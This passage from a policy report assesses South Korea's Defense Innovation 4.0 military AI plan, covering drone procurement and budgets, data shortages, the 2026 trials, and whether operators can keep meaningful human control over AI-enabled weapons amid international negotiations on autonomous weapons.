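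That reason does not apply to the vehicle, which had passed. DAPA selected it only weeks before the government finished its budget proposal, so most payments may fall due later, though that explanation appears in neither article. The project continues under its contract, and Hanwha says it will prepare for mass production as planned. The first phase is worth 49.6 billion won, and a follow-up worth about 500 billion won is under discussion. A small 2027 budget would therefore probably delay the vehicle rather than end the project. The published totals of the final budget do not show whether the Assembly restored the money.

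The government still plans to fund other ground robots. Choi reports that the same proposal includes 169.9 billion won for robots that find and remove explosives, about 19 times DAPA's whole request for the vehicle.

South Korean industry can build advanced weapons when the goal is realistic. In *韓國軍事科技發展*, a chapter for Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, Hsu (2024) admires how the country developed the KF-21. The developers settled for a fighter one step below the most advanced generation, gave the early aircraft an American engine and left features such as an internal weapons bay for later versions. Hsu is less impressed by earlier attempts to make procurement more efficient, which had limited effect. Applying the KF-21 approach to unmanned systems would mean accepting a simple drone now and improving it in service, which is hard while upgrades receive about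 1 per cent of force improvement money.

### Data, networks and software

Weak AI is harder to detect than the failures of the small drones, which crashed or missed a specification. In *Force Development for Defense Data in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024), Bae, who teaches at the Korea National Defense University, supports the direction of Defense Innovation 4.0 but argues that the military began with algorithms and neglected the data needed to train them. Bae thinks the military should have begun building up data at the start of the plan or even before it.

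In one of Bae's cases, the navy tried in 2021 and 2022 to build a collection of images for ship-recognition software. It had too few photographs of North Korean vessels, so the developers generated substitutes from 3D models, and the resulting data was very inaccurate. People had to label the images by hand, which was slow and introduced more errors. The project never reached the next stage, training the software on the images.

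Another project was meant to forecast the demand for spare parts, but there were too few recorded breakdowns to learn from. The army's combat training centre had collected plenty of numbers, but nobody had labelled them, so it was unclear what each one stood for. Work to convert them has since begun. The most successful project, which reads X-rays for lung disease and common fractures, worked because military hospitals had a large stock of images. AI has thus worked best where the military most resembles a civilian organisation, and there is no comparable stock of data on war with North Korea.

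Bae's most troubling example concerns testing. Evaluators had no real data for one weapon system, so they used invented data, and the system passed. It then performed poorly with the military's actual data. Passing a test under those conditions is weak evidence that a system works. The failed drone tests of 2026 are more encouraging in one respect, because evaluators rejected equipment that was not ready.

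The ministry has begun to improve its data and AI infrastructure. KIDA opened a defence data centre in January 2023, developers finished the first phase of a shared data and AI platform at the end of that year, and the weapons laboratory opened an AI centre in April 2024. But the platform runs on the ordinary defence network and not on the secret battlefield network. The armed services still lacked a common data standard when Bae wrote, and the military destroys classified records when their protection period ends, which removes data an AI system might have learned from.

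Networks are the other foundation, as Yang had argued since 2020. Two KIDA researchers, Na and Kim (2024), drew the same lesson from American experience in *유･무인복합체계(MUM-T) 발전방향에 대한 소고*, arguing that manned-unmanned teaming needs communications that can carry video and other information in any battlefield conditions. They also argued that the technology must lighten the load on the soldiers using it.

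Na and Kim also wanted lower barriers for start-ups, because civilian firms hold much of the expertise in AI. South Korea's large technology companies have shown little interest in defence, a small market with restrictive rules on intellectual property. In the 2027 budget the government more than doubled both its support for defence start-ups, to 12.4 billion won, and its funding for military trials of small firms' technology, to 17 billion won. The sums are small, but they address a problem several assessors have identified.

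### The trials of 2026

The ministry assigned the services their manned-unmanned teaming trials in 2022, but three years later it was still planning demonstrations of the AI-based version. In November 2025 officials discussed progress on AI policy after a series of meetings about how to demonstrate AI-based manned-unmanned systems, the Ministry of National Defense (2025) reported. As it planned its AI projects for 2026, the ministry said it now had the organisation and budget to begin practical work on AI, according to Asia Economy's *"AI Policy and Battle Assistants" to Be Introduced*.

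The trials reported in 2026 support only limited conclusions. In May, Hanwha demonstrated the Arion-SMET in Romania as part of a manned-unmanned combat system. The vehicle worked with other equipment well enough to interest a foreign buyer, and Romania, Canada and Finland have since asked for information about it. But the manufacturer ran this demonstration abroad, and it did not test how a South Korean brigade would use the vehicle on its own networks.

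The military's finding that the vehicle was fit for combat is stronger evidence because the military is the customer. However, the finding does not show whether a unit equipped with the vehicle could do the same job with fewer people. The army's October demonstration was more relevant to that question because soldiers and machines advanced together, but The Straits Times reported no results for jamming, breakdowns or long operations.

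The Ministry of National Defense plans to develop manned-unmanned systems in stages, starting with remote control, then testing automated operation, and then expanding semi-autonomous and finally fully autonomous systems. Hanwha aims for fully autonomous missions by 2035. Until then, people will have to steer or supervise the machines, and the savings will depend heavily on how many machines one soldier can handle, a number missing from press accounts of the 2026 trials.

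## Whether people would keep control of AI-based forces

When each soldier handles more machines, the ministry needs fewer troops, but each machine gets less attention. That matters little for a robot carrying water but a great deal for a weapon, because human control requires a person who can understand, direct and stop the use of force in time. The ministry has published stages for what its machines will do by themselves, but it has said much less about what people must still do.

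### The stages of autonomy

In the Ministry of National Defense's English summary, the last of the three stages runs from wider semi-automation to full automation, so the largest change in the soldier's role falls within a single stage. The ministry does not say what conditions would have to be met before it moved from semi-automation to full automation. The services' trials mainly test whether the equipment works.

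The summary gives no dates for these stages, but Yang reported some from a ministry roadmap for AI in his October 2022 column. Software with "initial" autonomy was to analyse images for surveillance and reconnaissance by 2023. By 2027, semi-autonomous systems such as unmanned combat vehicles and boats would recognise things and judge what they meant. From 2028 the ministry wanted fully autonomous AI, which would add "decision intelligence". The later dates now look optimistic beside Hanwha's target of 2035 for fully autonomous missions.

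Neither the ministry's summary nor Yang's column identifies who would authorise an attack at any stage. The term "decision intelligence" is ambiguous on this point. The Korean word, *gyeolsim*, is the military's usual term for a commander's decision, but the ministry's ideas for the final stage include both AI staff officers and autonomous combat systems. A general would remain in charge, at least formally, if software only ranked the options, but not if a combat system picked a target and fired.

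The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Under this definition, a vehicle with "full automation" of movement could drive itself across a minefield and carry a gun without being an autonomous weapon, as long as a soldier chooses the target and fires.

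Several of the trials the ministry assigned in 2022, such as searching for mines and clearing obstacles, are well on the safe side of this line, as is camera software that flags a figure near a border fence. The rifle-firing drone and the loitering munitions in the 2027 budget are closer to it, and whether they cross it depends on software and orders the ministry has not published.

### How approval could become a formality

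Some weapons on the safe side of the ICRC's line still worry critics. They argue that fewer soldiers will supervise more machines, because the plan's purpose is to save troops, and that decisions will speed up, because the machines find targets faster than people do and the enemy has machines too. They expect soldiers with too many decisions and too little time to start approving whatever the software recommends, so that the software in effect chooses the target even though a soldier still presses the button.

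An operator can quickly run out of time to check alerts. Suppose one operator watches a stretch of border through cameras, drones and ground sensors, and the software raises 40 alerts in ten minutes. If each alert takes 30 seconds to check properly, checking them all takes 20 minutes. If the alerts arrive evenly, one every 15 seconds, the last will wait nearly ten minutes to be checked. In that time, a small drone flying at 60 km/h would travel almost ten kilometres.

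| Arrangement in the invented case | Attention needed | Attention available | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, 30 seconds per alert | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | Half the alerts are still waiting when the ten minutes end |
| One operator, 15 seconds per alert | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | Every alert gets half the proper check |
| Software discards half the alerts first | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | Nobody checks the 20 it discarded |
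| Two operators, 30 seconds per alert | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | Just enough, but a sudden burst still causes a queue |
| Three operators, 30 seconds per alert | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | Some slack, at the price of two more soldiers on every shift |

The numbers are made up, and a quiet sector might produce four alerts a night. The third premise also depends on what the weapon does when nobody answers, which the case doesn't specify. If it holds its fire, an overloaded operator misses targets but keeps control of the shooting. If it fires unless someone stops it, the 20 unreviewed alerts could become 20 attacks that nobody approved. Engineers call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". The ministry's stages do not distinguish between them, though this distinction matters more for control than the one between semi-automation and full automation.

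Adding operators is the simplest way to reduce the number of alerts each one handles, but it cancels some of the troop savings. Staffing one more seat around the clock takes at least three soldiers working eight-hour shifts, not counting cover for leave and training. Before the ministry sets troop numbers for the border outposts, where its target for saving troops is clearest, it should therefore determine how many alerts one operator can safely handle. No published trial of the plan's systems is known to have measured this.

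Limits on the weapon itself would require fewer people. Autonomous weapons have existed for years, but Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) notes that militaries have restricted their targets and how long and where they operate. If an anti-drone gun may fire only at small aircraft, inside one base and during an attack, the commander has made the important choices beforehand and the software has little left to decide. Human Rights Watch argues that advances in AI are eroding such restrictions, so this reply to the criticism holds only if the ministry writes the restrictions down and keeps them.

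Defensive use is easier to justify. Incoming rockets leave seconds for a decision and have nobody aboard, and people may die if they are not shot down. But the label "defensive" is a poor guide on the border, where a person walking south may be an infiltrator or a defector. It is an even poorer guide for the Kill Chain, which the ministry also regards as defence. Software that mistook an ordinary lorry for a missile launcher about to fire could prompt South Korea to strike first and start a war, so the case for careful review is strongest here, although there may also be the least time for it.

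Another argument is that automation strengthens human judgement. In *AI 윤리기준을 고려한 국방 AI 적용 가속화 방안 연구*, a master's thesis at Hansung University on speeding up the military's use of AI, Lee Sang-yeol (2025) points out that people cannot fight indefinitely without sleep and make errors of judgement under extreme stress. Lee expects AI to take over gathering and sifting information so that commanders can concentrate on the fight. This is plausible if the software saves commanders more time than they lose to the faster pace of battle. But Lee also wants commanders to rely less on intuition and experience, which officers would use to notice the software's mistakes.

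### Yang's case for speed

The pressure to decide faster has grown since the ministry wrote the plan. In May 2026 Yang published *이란 전쟁이 韓 국방에 던진 질문은*, a magazine column on what that year's war in Iran meant for South Korea's defence. He wrote that the American campaign quickly disabled Iran's military without a large ground force. According to Yang, the United States combined AI-based surveillance, satellites, drones and precision strikes in one network, and AI drastically cut the time needed to collect information and to identify and rank targets. He concluded that how fast a military decides now matters more than the quality of its tanks, aircraft or ships.

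He applied this to South Korea's AI and drone policy in general, without naming Defense Innovation 4.0. He thought the military was adding some AI functions to its existing equipment, buying too few cheap drones, and testing weapons over years while the software changed in weeks or months. His first recommendation was AI-based command and control.

Yang warned of a "paradox of speed," in which people have less time to intervene as AI goes deeper into decision-making, until machines are reacting to machines. He wrote that automated detection and response around the Strait of Hormuz had repeatedly raised fears that local clashes would escalate. He argued that human hesitation used to work as a kind of safety device and was disappearing. His last recommendation was therefore to make control over AI and its speed part of deterrence.

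The first and last recommendations conflict, and Yang does not say how to reconcile them. The military could, for example, speed up collecting images, sharing positions and choosing which unit should respond, but keep a fixed minimum time for review before a strike that could widen a war. This would lose some of the advantage Yang wants, since an enemy without such a rule could act sooner. The rule would also need exceptions for incoming fire.

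The war in Iran is also an imperfect model for South Korea, because the United States chose when to begin and faced a weaker opponent. South Korea expects to respond to a nuclear-armed neighbour whose artillery can reach the Seoul area, so it would have less time and more to lose from a mistake. Yang also reports widespread satellite-navigation jamming, electronic attack and false data in the war, and argues that misleading an enemy's judgement can matter more than destroying its weapons. An operator given false data would approve the wrong target with 30 seconds to decide, and might do so even with five minutes. People would therefore need a second source of information, as well as enough time, to keep control.

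His call for faster testing also has a drawback. If an update can change how software recognises a target, a test of last month's version is weak evidence of how this month's will behave. The military would have to repeat at least part of the safety testing with every update, which is possible but would take more testers and better data than the forces have had.

### Who has examined the question

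Few people who have assessed Defense Innovation 4.0 by name have discussed human control of AI. Kim's warning about fully automated weapons is an exception. The Korean studies of planning and procurement are mostly about how to get AI into service sooner.

Lee Sang-yeol's thesis also aims to speed up military AI, but it treats a lack of trust as one of the obstacles. Lee interviewed defence specialists and surveyed 27 people working on AI in the services, the ministry and research institutes, a group too small and specialised to represent the armed forces or the public. The first of the thesis's eight proposals is a set of ethical standards for defence AI: safety, transparency, robustness, controllability and accountability. South Korea had already published national ethical standards for AI in 2020, but Lee thought the military needed its own.

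The best-known protest over South Korean military AI came before Defense Innovation 4.0. In 2018 more than 50 AI researchers from around the world announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean science university, because it had opened a defence AI centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. They called it off within a week, after the university's president promised that KAIST would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. The ministry's summary of the plan contains no promise as specific as this. International campaigners have since concentrated on a treaty, and they criticise autonomous weapons everywhere rather than this plan in particular.

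### Promises abroad and rules at home

South Korea's diplomats have been unusually active on military AI. The country hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. About 60 countries endorsed the summit's Blueprint for Action, which is not legally binding, but China did not. The Blueprint calls for appropriate human involvement in military AI, including human judgement and control over the use of force. Its firmest language on human control concerns nuclear weapons, which South Korea does not have.

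The Republic of Korea and the Netherlands introduced the first UN General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024, to collect states' views on the technology's opportunities and risks. The Assembly's disarmament committee adopted the third annual version on 30 October 2026 with 171 states in favour, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026). This version adds a "structured dialogue" on responsible use. Support is wide partly because the resolution demands little.

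South Korea has also given the UN its own principles. It wrote that military AI should be "ethical and human-centric" and comply with international law, and that people remain responsible for its effects because accountability "can never be transferred to machines". Under these principles, a person could be held responsible for an attack without having had time to prevent it. In the invented case, the operator would be responsible for 40 decisions but could examine only 20 of them.

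The foreign ministry leads this diplomacy, while the defence ministry and DAPA decide what the forces buy, and a principle announced in New York does not automatically become a military order. The defence ministry has no known binding rule on who must approve an attack by an AI-enabled weapon, or on how many such weapons one person may supervise. The laws of war still require the forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever weapon they use.

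The AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI, does not fill the gap. It took effect in January 2026 and requires human oversight of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in health care or lending, but it exempts AI used only for defence or national security, such as that in a loitering munition. Governments make such exemptions for reasons that include secrecy and the poor fit between consumer law and combat. The usual answer is a separate set of military rules, as Lee proposed.

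South Korea has been more cautious in the separate diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution proposing informal consultations in New York. In 2025, 156 states backed another resolution, which urged governments to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation". Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition campaigning for a treaty, welcomed it for that reason. South Korea's votes on the two resolutions remain to be confirmed, but its statements show what its reservations are. The Republic of Korea (2024) referred to a joint explanation of vote, delivered with other states, for its position on the New York consultations.

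South Korea prefers to negotiate rules through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In a November 2025 working paper, the Republic of Korea (2025) called the convention's expert group the most appropriate place for the work and warned against "hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion". The CCW includes the main arms producers, so rules made there would bind them. But its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. North Korea is not a party, so Seoul also has to consider that the rules would restrain its own forces but not those of its main enemy.

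On 21 November 2026 the CCW's members agreed to hold talks on new rules within two years. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). South Korea, a party to the CCW, did not block the consensus, which keeps the work in the forum it had asked for. It is not known to have published a statement on the outcome, and it is unclear whether it wants binding rules.

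The talks also start from a weakened text. The expert group's September report lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). An operator would need these properties to understand why a machine had chosen a target. If the negotiators keep to their timetable, they will finish in late 2028, the year the ministry's 2022 roadmap set for fully autonomous AI to begin.
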